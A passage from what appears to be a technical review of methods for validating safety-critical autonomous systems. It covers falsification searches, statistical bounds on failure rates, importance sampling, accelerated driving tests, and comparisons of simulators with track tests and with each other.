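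| In a line of five cars, the last gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 s | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| In the same line, the last gap regularly reaches 15 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in 10 s | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | no result |
| Neural network keeps a steam condenser's pressure within limits | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | no result |

Guided search helps when failures are rare, as it did with ACAS X. When a large share of inputs causes failures, random search finds one quickly, and an optimiser guided by a misleading score can do worse than random search. CRLFal did well wherever results were reported, using at most 100 simulations per attempt, but it has no reported results for the neural-network controllers.

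A new entrant, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, giving it feedback on how close earlier ones came to failure. In all ten attempts, its first simulation broke the speed requirement. The prompts kept the original signal names, such as "throttle" and "brake", which could have led GPT-5 to try full throttle. The contest's systems are also public, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data.

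Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) declare no winner in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. The teams ran their own tools, and some tuned them for each requirement. One team studied how each system worked and then wrote hints for its optimiser by hand. The systems are few and far simpler than a self-driving car. Khandait and colleagues added the artificial models because the field lacks benchmarks.

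Results from research on driving are harder to compare. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, counted more than 100 different baseline methods in the studies it covered, so studies rarely share a baseline. The earlier replication by Giamattei and colleagues shows that a reported advantage can depend on how collisions are detected. Haq and colleagues had found in 2023 that MORLOT, a tool based on reinforcement learning, exposed more violations than random testing. In their comparison, however, random testing used the distance rule for collisions, while MORLOT also used the collision sensor. When both used the sensor in the replication, the difference disappeared, with 6.15 violations per session for MORLOT on the straight road and 6.20 for random testing.

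Giamattei and colleagues then built a better learner that concentrated on collisions with the vehicle in front. On two of three routes, it found about twice as many of these collisions as random testing. It found fewer on the third, a left-turn route, because it received a reward at every step for bringing the two vehicles closer together and found ways to keep them close without a crash.

### When a search finds nothing

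In 82 of their 100 two-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues found no near mid-air collision. They say they cannot tell whether none was possible or the search missed it. The contest shows that a search can miss failures that exist. Random search found no failure in 15,000 simulations on the 8-unit gap in the line of cars, while CRLFal typically needed about 40 to find one. No tool found a violation of the steam condenser requirement, and these results don't show whether the controller is safe or the searches were too weak.

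If a random sample of runs from a realistic model of operation contains no failures, it supports a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. A guided search that finds no failures does not support such a limit, because the optimiser chooses runs for being close to failure. The search is reassuring only to the extent that the optimiser is good at finding failures in that particular system, which is unknown until it finds one.

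Coverage measures are meant to fill this gap by recording how much of the space of scenarios the tests have explored. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes one based on the physical area the tests cover, and notes that search-based methods still have difficulty ensuring varied scenarios and sufficient testing. Variety matters because a search can return many slight variations of the same crash. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses a language model to write crash scenarios, relies on instructions in the prompt to keep them varied, and its evaluation does not compare it with any method that searches for variety.

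A coverage score is easy to compute when a scenario has two or three settings, but most scenarios have many more. In the contest's line of cars, the input is a throttle and a brake value for each of 20 time segments, or 40 numbers. Dividing each number's range into a low and a high half gives 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, and the limit is 1,500 simulations. Even testing every combination once could miss a failure, because each combination covers a range of values.

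Part-X, another tool in the contest, estimates the share of all inputs that cause a failure, with 95% confidence limits. For the 8-unit gap, it found no failures and put both limits at zero, although other tools did find failures. The share may simply be tiny in that case, but Part-X also reported an upper limit of zero for a requirement that a car stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random search found a violation of that requirement after 74 simulations on average, which implies that more than 1% of inputs violate it. If both tools drew on the same inputs, as the rules for that part of the contest suggest, the limit is wrong. Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse these estimates in depth.

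### Searching to improve a design

None of this counts against a search meant to improve the design rather than certify it. A developer who finds a counterexample can replay it, look for the cause and change the system, without having to know what it would have meant to find none. Lee and colleagues used their results this way, reporting them to the ACAS X team while the design could still change. Comparing ACAS X with TCAS also gave the designers a list of encounters in which the new system did worse, which an average collision rate would have hidden.

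This is a good defence of the method, but it limits how the method can be used in a safety case. A developer can cite the failures found, the changes made in response, and the reasons for leaving some failures unfixed. The counterexamples are also useful as tests for every later version. But passing them only shows that a new version handles those encounters. The change that fixed the earlier failures may have created others, so the developer has to search again.

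Searching for failures can help with certification as well as design. Lee and colleagues write that understanding the remaining collision risk was important both for certifying ACAS X and for improving it. A regulator who has to accept some risk will want to know what the remaining failures look like. A search can provide examples, but it cannot show that it has found them all.

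## Whole-system simulation that estimates how often failures occur

To estimate how often a system fails, a developer has to replace the guided search with runs drawn at random from a distribution that resembles real use, and count the failures. A safe system will often have none, in which case a simple rule gives an upper confidence bound on its failure rate.

### The counting rule

Suppose that each run fails with the same unknown probability p and that the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all pass is

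(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

when p is small. It drops to 5% when pn is about 3, since e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. If p were greater than 3/n, a clean record over n runs would have been less than 5% likely. In statistical terms, n runs without a failure bound the failure probability at about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.

For example, 15,000 random runs on the line of cars in the ARCH-COMP contest produced no failures, so the rule gives an upper bound of one in 5,000 on the share of inputs that fail. Other tools did find failures there, which is consistent with the bound because a small share of a very large set of inputs can still include many failures.

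The rule becomes discouraging at the reliability levels required in aviation. According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), the requirement most often quoted for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each with a 30-year life, would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini consider that exemption unreasonable.

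A developer needs about three billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one per billion hours, which for a single aircraft would mean about 340,000 years of continuous flight.

### Attempts to get round the numbers

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how long a tester would wait for the first failure. If a system fails with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once only shortens the wait to 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

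Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of claiming high reliability from less testing. One is to repair each fault as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. They took data from an experimental program whose failure probability had dropped from 98% per input after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the last of those would take about 340,000 years to appear.

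Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing one improves reliability only slightly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to be confident that it has not except another long period of running without failure.

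The other approach is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. This estimate depends on the assumption of independence, which appears to be false. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Testing also cannot establish independence at very high reliability. Butler and Finelli point out that if two versions failed together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not reveal a joint failure.

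Using neural networks does not prevent a system's two channels from failing together. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) note in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that an input that is hard for one channel is likely to make the other fail too.

### The same arithmetic on the road

Cars have a less demanding benchmark, since human drivers crash far more often than airliners suffer catastrophic failures. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles self-driving cars would need to cover to show how their safety compares with that of American drivers. The columns give the human rates per 100 million miles in 2013.

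| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

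The top row applies the counting rule again, dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The second row is much larger because a precise estimate requires observing enough failures. The relative error of a count of x failures is about 1/√x, so an estimate within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures, which in this case are deaths.

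These figures are a strong argument against relying on test drives before release to estimate death rates, but a weaker one for crash rates, which a few million miles can already usefully bound. The human benchmark is also less reliable than it appears in the table, because Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, and the human death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

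### What earlier evidence can contribute

The counting rule uses only the test results. An assessor may also have evidence from design reviews, component tests and the record of earlier products, which Bayesian statistics can take into account. The assessor states a prior distribution, which expresses how likely each failure rate is given that evidence, and then updates it with the test results.

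Littlewood and Strigini work this out for a prior with two adjustable numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

With a = 1, the number b acts like failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the system before testing. An assessor with no prior knowledge sets b = 0. Under the formula, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The same prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which agrees with the counting rule. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 would need b = 999,000, so almost all the confidence would come from before the test.

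An assessor might try to justify such a prior with the development method's record. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable product in all n of its past projects, and the assessor started with no opinion of the method, the expected chance of success on the next project is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Strigini add that quantitative evidence of such success hardly exists for most methods. Collecting it would have required the same impossible tests on the earlier products.

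Even a well-informed assessor rarely has enough evidence to justify a complete prior distribution, and choosing the rest for mathematical convenience can make the result too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose conservative Bayesian inference for neural networks. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example a confidence θ that the probability of failure per demand (each occasion on which the system has to act) is at most ε. The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

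In a simple case one can find the worst prior by hand. Let the requirement be a failure probability of at most r, where r is larger than ε. The worst prior puts all the belief in good systems at exactly ε, where they pass tests least often, and all the remaining belief just above r, where unacceptable systems pass most often. After n clean demands, the probability that the system meets the requirement is at least

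θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ]

If r = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 10⁻⁵, the counting rule requires 30,000 demands without a failure. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure probability is at most ε needs only about 8,300 to become 95% confident that it is at most r. One who starts out 50% confident needs about 32,700, so the prior evidence does not reduce the amount of testing required.

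The Bayesian reply to the 1993 papers is therefore correct but limited. Prior evidence can reduce the required testing several-fold, which is valuable when the target is modest. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in 10⁻¹⁰ would still need some 830 million failure-free hours. An assessor who was already 95% confident would need none, but the argument would then depend on the source of that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from proofs about the network and theoretical limits on its error, but they list how to justify such priors as an open problem. Their method also assumes that the network stays fixed, demands are independent, and the conditions of use do not change.

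### Cheap runs and an assumed world

Each run takes less time in simulation. A thousand computers that each simulate flight 100 times faster than real time would cover three billion hours in about three and a half years. Butler and Finelli had considered faster-than-real-time testing and expected little from it, partly because checking each answer often took longer than producing it. That objection is now much weaker for simple models. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight-test campaigns, whereas Julian and colleagues simulated 10 million encounters for their ACAS Xu networks.

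The estimate now depends on a distribution that someone has to write down. Real traffic supplies scenarios in the right proportions, at least for the place and season of the test, but a simulator produces only what its authors put in. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) makes the dependence explicit. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in normal traffic, and let I(x) be 1 if the scenario ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The crash rate μ is the average of I(x) over p, and the plain estimate from n random scenarios is

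μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from p.

More runs bring μ̂ closer to the crash rate under p. They do nothing to bring p closer to real traffic.

Aviation has put more work than most fields into getting p right. An encounter model is a probability model of how aircraft fly when they are close to each other. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues describe how developers built the models used for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They extracted the encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another. One network generates the starting situation, including regularities such as aircraft flying faster at high altitude. The other moves the encounter forward one step at a time. If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, the model has to generate their paths jointly, because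 the controller's instructions connect them. If the aircraft are flying by sight without a controller, it can generate each path separately.

There may be too few recordings of new kinds of aircraft, such as air taxis, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement. Simulating more encounters cannot make up for the missing recordings.

### The risk ratio

Developers usually summarise the results of such simulations as a risk ratio, meaning near mid-air collisions with the system divided by near mid-air collisions without it. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, calculate it as

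Σ wᵢ P(near mid-air collision in encounter i with the system) / Σ wᵢ P(near mid-air collision in encounter i without it)

where the weight wᵢ comes from the encounter model and the probabilities allow for altimeter errors. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets a target of at most 0.18 when the intruder has no avoidance system and 0.04 when it has one. Earlier simulations, which the 2025 review cites, credited TCAS with reducing the risk about 8-fold and 62-fold in these two cases, or ratios of roughly 0.13 and 0.02.

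Some modelling errors cancel in a ratio, but errors in the mix of encounters do not. If the model doubles the collision risk in every kind of encounter, both with and without the system, the ratio stays the same. But suppose a system prevents 95% of collisions between crossing aircraft and none between aircraft meeting head-on. If a tenth of the collisions without the system are head-on, the ratio is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, which meets the 0.18 target. If a fifth are head-on, the ratio is 0.24, which misses the target.

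In the 2022 study, the gap between two systems depended heavily on which encounters were simulated. One system tells an aircraft to speed up or slow down without leaving its path, which does not help in a head-on encounter. The other orders turns. In encounters between cruising aircraft, the speed system's risk ratio was at least six times that of the turning system. In encounters with a hovering helicopter, the ratios were 0.209 for the speed system and 0.172 for the turning system.

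The ratio also does not account for how often encounters happen, so it cannot be used on its own to calculate collisions per flight hour. Its numerator counts together collisions the system failed to prevent and those it caused, which a pilot or regulator may well want to know separately.

### Importance sampling

Plain random sampling is slow even in a simulator. The relative error of the estimate is about

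√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ)

so a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of one in a million, those 100 failures take about 100 million runs.

Importance sampling makes dangerous runs more frequent and then corrects for having done so. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the procedure for driving. The tester constructs a harsher distribution q, for instance one with more aggressive drivers, draws scenarios from it, records which ones end in a crash, and converts the result back to normal traffic:

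μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), with each xᵢ drawn from q.

If a scenario is 50 times more common under q than in normal traffic, p, each crash in it counts as a fiftieth of a crash. On average, this weighting exactly cancels the change in frequency, because q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x). This works only if q can produce every crash that p can. A simulator with only aggressive drivers would miss every crash that involves a calm driver, and reweighting could not recover those crashes.

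For example, suppose that the intruder turns suddenly towards the ownship in one encounter out of 10,000, and that the avoidance system fails in 1% of those encounters and never fails otherwise. The failure rate is then one in a million. A tester who makes the intruder turn in half of all runs gives each failure a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Failures now occur in 0.5% of runs, so 20,000 runs produce about 100 failures. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million.

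A better sampler would also favour the sudden turns that the system cannot handle. If half of its runs failed, and the failures appeared in their natural proportions, about 100 runs would give the same 10% error. In theory, a perfect sampler would need only one run, but building it requires knowing μ beforehand. In practice, engineers improve q in stages. The cross-entropy method, which the 2025 review recommends for this, runs a batch of simulations, shifts q towards the runs that came closest to failure, and repeats.

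### The failure that the sampler never visits

The method's weakness is that q is based on failures that its designer already knows about or that occurred in earlier runs. Suppose the system in the example also fails when the intruder's altitude reports freeze, and that these failures occur in five encounters per million. The true failure rate is then six in a million. The sampler was built around sudden turns, so it produces a failure from frozen reports in only one run out of ten million.

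In 20,000 runs, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is one in 500. So in 499 cases out of 500, the tester reports a rate of about one in a million, a sixth of the true value, with a standard error of only 10%. In the remaining case, a single failure with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to one in 400. The estimate is correct on average over all 500 cases, so the method is called unbiased, but hardly any tester would benefit from that. Nor can the tester detect the problem from the standard error, because it is computed from the same runs, which contain no trace of the second failure.

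One precaution is to draw some of the runs from p itself. This limits the weights, so a single unexpected failure can no longer ruin the estimate. But protection against unknown failures still depends on the number of these plain runs. If 2,000 of the 20,000 runs come from p and none of them fails, the counting rule bounds the probability of unknown failures at about one in 700. Importance sampling saves runs on the failures that someone has anticipated, but ruling out the others takes as many runs as it would with plain sampling.

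Some failures also lie outside p. Designers mostly use encounter models to generate encounters between two aircraft. The conflicting instructions that Lee and colleagues found in ACAS X prototypes arose only with three aircraft, so no estimate based on pairs could have included them.

### Accelerated driving tests

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) is the main study of this kind for driving. Feng and colleagues started with a model of ordinary traffic built from recorded driving, then trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to create dangerous situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly here because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the rare moments that matter have little influence on what the program learns. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes the uneventful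 moments from the training data so that the program learns only from situations in which a crash is possible.

Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. The tracks were real, but the surrounding traffic existed only in the simulator, an arrangement known as augmented reality, so the car could meet a dangerous driver without risking a collision. They report that their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient than testing in ordinary simulated traffic. At that rate, the 100 million runs in the example above would fall to between 1,000 and 100,000.

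This large gain makes it practical to estimate crash rates on a test track. Feng and colleagues claim that the acceleration introduces no bias, but only relative to their model of traffic. If the model contains too few drunk drivers, the accelerated estimate will be wrong in the same way as an unaccelerated one. The estimate can also miss kinds of crash that the trained cars seldom provoke. Because simulated cars reflect no light or radar waves, this kind of test gives better evidence about the vehicle's decisions and handling than about its sensors.

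*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) drew on this work. Its successor, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), addresses the problem of the traffic model. It describes a "driving intelligence test" that estimates a vehicle's crash rate using the same combination of natural and deliberately dangerous traffic. The paper acknowledges that a simulator can reproduce everyday driving realistically and still produce dangerous events at the wrong frequency, because recordings of everyday driving contain so few of them.

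The proposed correction uses studies of real crashes that indicate how much each human error, such as inattention, contributes to each type of crash. The researchers assume that crashes caused by an error increase in proportion to how often people make it, which lets them adjust the frequency of errors until the simulated crash types occur as often as the real ones. They call this assumption simplifying but necessary. It is reasonable for crashes with a single cause, but the correction is inaccurate when a crash needs two errors at once. For example, if a crash happens only when one driver pulls out without looking while the other is distracted, doubling the frequency of both errors makes it four times as common.

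Simulated traffic that matches human crash statistics may also still be unrealistic for a self-driving car. Human drivers may behave differently around the car, and it may crash in situations that people handle easily and that rarely appear in crash records. Measurements of the real vehicle can correct some of this error, but they require some of the real-world testing that simulation was meant to avoid.

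## Experiments that compare simulation with reality

A collision rate from a simulator applies to the real machine only if the two behave alike. The simulation gap is the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave in the same situation. The most direct way to measure it is to run the same tests in both and compare the results. This shows developers what share of the tests that fail in simulation also fail in reality, and what share of those that pass in simulation also pass in reality.

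### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured both shares with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ with three cameras, a precise satellite receiver and a lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that uses neural networks to pick out obstacles in the lidar data. They tested it on a track at GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed copy of the site in a simulator called LGSVL.

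In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and then walks on. The runs varied in the delay before the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the hesitation. A run failed if the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's centre. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre and its sides are less than a metre from it, so not every failure was a collision.

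Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 random variations of a scenario, of which 2% failed. They chose seven to repeat on a track: two that had failed, three that had passed but had settings close to those of failing tests, and two that had passed, as had tests with similar settings. On the track, a motor pulled a dummy across the road. Eight people needed half a day for setup and another half day for about 25 runs.

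| Test | Smallest distance in simulation (m) | Smallest distances on the track (m) | Track runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The simulated failures recurred in 5 of 8 runs (63%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. The simulated passes recurred in 14 of 15 runs (93%). If all the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 24–91% for the failures and 68–99.8% for the passes. The real uncertainty is larger, because the eight runs repeat only two tests and the fifteen repeat only five. Fremont and colleagues also chose these tests deliberately, so neither percentage describes all 1,294 simulated tests.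 Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019, so the figures are a poor guide to current driving systems.

M3, the only test that passed in simulation but failed on the track, had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven. A large distance in the simulator therefore did not show that a test would be safe on the track. The failure of tests with similar settings was a better warning.

### Why the passes matter more

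*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which are simulated failures that do not happen in reality, from false confidence, which arises when a simulator fails to expose real failures. A false alarm wastes engineering time, but a developer who repeats the test on a track will discover the mistake. Developers rarely repeat tests that passed in simulation, since the point of simulating is to avoid running most tests physically, so a wrong pass can go into the safety case unnoticed.

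Passes also far outnumbered failures, with about 26 of the 1,294 simulated tests failing. If five-eighths of those failures were real, the simulator found about 16 real failures. If one in 15 of the other 1,268 tests would have failed on the track, it missed about 85. The true number missed is probably lower, because three of the five passing tests run on the track were close to failing ones. But the confidence limits above allow anything from 2 missed failures to about 400, so the experiment cannot show whether the simulator found most of the real failures or only a few.

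### What a matching result proves

Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four of the track runs five times each, using the timings that the equipment had actually achieved. They measured the worst deviation between the car's paths, counting an error of one metre or a shift of one second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 on this scale, and the five simulations of one run differed from each other by 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. With a small enough bound on this deviation, engineers could apply proofs about the simulated car to the real one, but Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough.

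The six track failures had three likely causes. In four, Apollo's planner alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The two failures of test F1 had different causes, so a test that fails both in simulation and on the track may fail for different reasons.

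Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Test F1 failed in two of its four track runs. If its true chance of failure is 50%, even a perfect simulator would match a single track run only half the time, so the 63% doesn't prove that the simulator was poor. A fairer experiment would repeat each test many times in both settings and compare the failure rates. Reliably distinguishing a 50% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 40 runs in each setting. That is more track runs for one test than Fremont and colleagues made for all seven.

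### A small car with corrupted images

Small cars make larger experiments affordable. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a radio-controlled car one-sixteenth of full size, with the same kind of track and simulated copy as in their 2023 study of component tests. They tested three steering networks with camera images corrupted in 19 ways, at five strengths each, which gave 285 one-lap tests on the real track and another 285 in simulation.

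Of the 86 tests that passed in simulation, 61 (71%) also passed on the real track. In 21 of the other 25, the real car left the track and could not get back. The paper's tables also imply that about 181 (91%) of the 199 tests that failed in simulation also failed on the real track.

The GoMentum experiment showed the reverse pattern, with simulated passes holding in reality more often than simulated failures recurred. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Most corrupted runs failed in both settings, so a simulated failure would often have matched a real one by coincidence. Only 28% of all physical runs succeeded, compared with 71% of those that followed a simulated pass. The simulator was therefore informative, even though more than a quarter of its passes were wrong. The shares of simulated passes and failures that recur in reality are not fixed properties of a simulator,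 because both depend on how hard the tests are.

The errors went in both directions. When the researchers changed the brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the car stayed on the track throughout 18 of 45 simulated laps but 7 of 45 real ones. With adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern computed to mislead the network, it stayed on the track throughout 4 of 36 simulated laps and 14 of 36 real ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise in real camera images weakens the attack. A developer could not correct for both errors by applying one safety margin to all the simulated results.

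Unlike in the track experiment, the researchers trained a separate network for each setting, on recordings from that setting, so some of the differences may come from the networks and not from the simulator. They also ran each test only once, at no more than 5 km/h and without traffic.

Their most practical result is a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the track. They measured each network's uncertainty by running it repeatedly on the same image, with random nodes switched off each time, and seeing how much its answers varied. Physically testing the 42 passes with the highest uncertainty, about half the total, exposed 21 of the 25 hidden failures. This is a good use of a limited track budget, but four of the 44 unchecked passes, about one in eleven, were still wrong.

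### Replacing the simulator piece by piece

A newer experiment examines which part of the simulation causes the gap. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a similar small car around obstacles on two indoor tracks. They ran hundreds of matched tests with two driving systems, a single network and a system with separate modules for perception and planning. Each test could run in four ways:

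- Software in the loop: the simulator supplies both the images and the car's motion.
- Vehicle in the loop: the real car moves, but the driving system receives simulated images. Cameras around the track measure the car's position so that the simulator can show the matching view.
- Mixed reality: the real car uses its own sensors, and the software adds virtual obstacles to their data.
- Real world: the car, sensors and obstacles are all real.

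The fully simulated tests underestimated how much real runs vary. Using the real car made the motion more realistic but did not correct the errors in the images, which affected the car's behaviour more than the errors in its motion did. Mixed reality came closest to the real tests and was the only one of the three substitutes to reproduce the real failures.

For systems like these, better images would therefore improve simulated tests more than better vehicle physics. The result may not apply to a full-size car braking hard on a wet road, where the physics is much harder to model than that of a small car indoors. Mixed reality also reduces a weakness of the augmented-reality tests that Feng and colleagues ran with Autoware, in which the surrounding traffic was invisible to the real sensors. But a virtual obstacle added to a real image is still rendered, so the method tests detection of the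 obstacle less well than detection of the real background.

### The same scenario in two simulators

A developer without a test track can at least check whether a second simulator agrees with the first. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians, in PreScan and in Pro-SiVIC, another commercial simulator. They used a minimal scene, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing from the right. In each simulator, a search produced 400 scenarios in which the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian. They counted a scenario as a failure if PeVi also did not detect the pedestrian. They then ran each set in the other simulator.

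| Tests first run in | Then repeated in | Failures that recurred | Passes that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGSVL simulator (Fremont and colleagues) | full-size car | 5 of 8 runs (63%) | 14 of 15 runs (93%) |
| Small-car simulator (Stocco and colleagues) | small car | about 181 of 199 (91%) | 61 of 86 (71%) |
| PreScan (Borg and colleagues) | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) |
| Pro-SiVIC (Borg and colleagues) | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) |

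Two-thirds of the PreScan failures (151 cases) did not recur in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of them, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, PeVi detected the pedestrian. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the simulators move a car and a person on a straight road.

An engineer would also have drawn different conclusions about PeVi's weaknesses from each simulator. In PreScan, most failures occurred when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h, whereas in Pro-SiVIC they depended mainly on the pedestrian's walking direction. Poor performance at high speed was the only weakness common to both simulators, with PeVi failing in every scenario at 72 km/h or more.

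The search probably exaggerates the disagreement, because it selects scenarios that are dangerous in one simulator, and a small difference in timing can make such a scenario harmless in another. The simulators might well agree more often on ordinary scenarios. Borg and colleagues had no real tests of PeVi to compare with, so their results don't show which simulator was more realistic.

They recommend using more than one simulator, an idea other researchers have since developed. In *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a combination of two simulators predicted a lane-keeping network's failures better than either alone. However, the predictions were compared with failures in a third simulation, a digital twin, rather than with those of a real car. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a search that runs scenarios in several simulators from the start,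 because tests on which simulators agree should be more reliable.

Checking whether two simulators agree is a reasonable way to sort out false alarms. Agreement is weaker support for passes, because both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as glare from a wet road, and agree on a wrong answer. Engineers faced the same problem when they hoped separately written programs would fail independently.

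### The same scenario twice in one simulator

A simulated test can also pass on one run and fail on another although nothing has changed. Software engineers call such a test flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random driving tests ten times each and counted the tests whose verdict changed between runs. For each driving system, the table gives the requirement on which this happened most often.

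| Driving system | Simulator | Tests | Requirement | Tests whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in controller | CARLA | 1,000 | keep away from the pavement and fixed objects | 16% |
| Pylot, with separate modules | CARLA | 1,000 | keep away from other vehicles | 6% |
| Transfuser, a single network | CARLA | 100 | stay in lane | 40% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver | BeamNG | 1,000 | keep away from other vehicles | 74% |
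| BeamNG's built-in driver, empty one-lane road | BeamNG | 1,000 | stay in lane | 1% |

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 of the flaky tests. Some of the variation between runs looked realistic. In one test, for example, the car narrowly missed a bicycle in one run and hit it in another. Other runs were physically absurd. In eight tests the car suddenly began to spin on the spot, and in one the street disappeared beneath it. Realistic variation helps testers assess risk, but they can learn nothing about the driving system from a street that disappears.

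Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*, found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none were in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator. Flakiness is therefore avoidable, but a consistent verdict may still be wrong. The real Lincoln's results also varied, and a simulator that repeats each run exactly cannot show this variation unless the tester deliberately changes the conditions.

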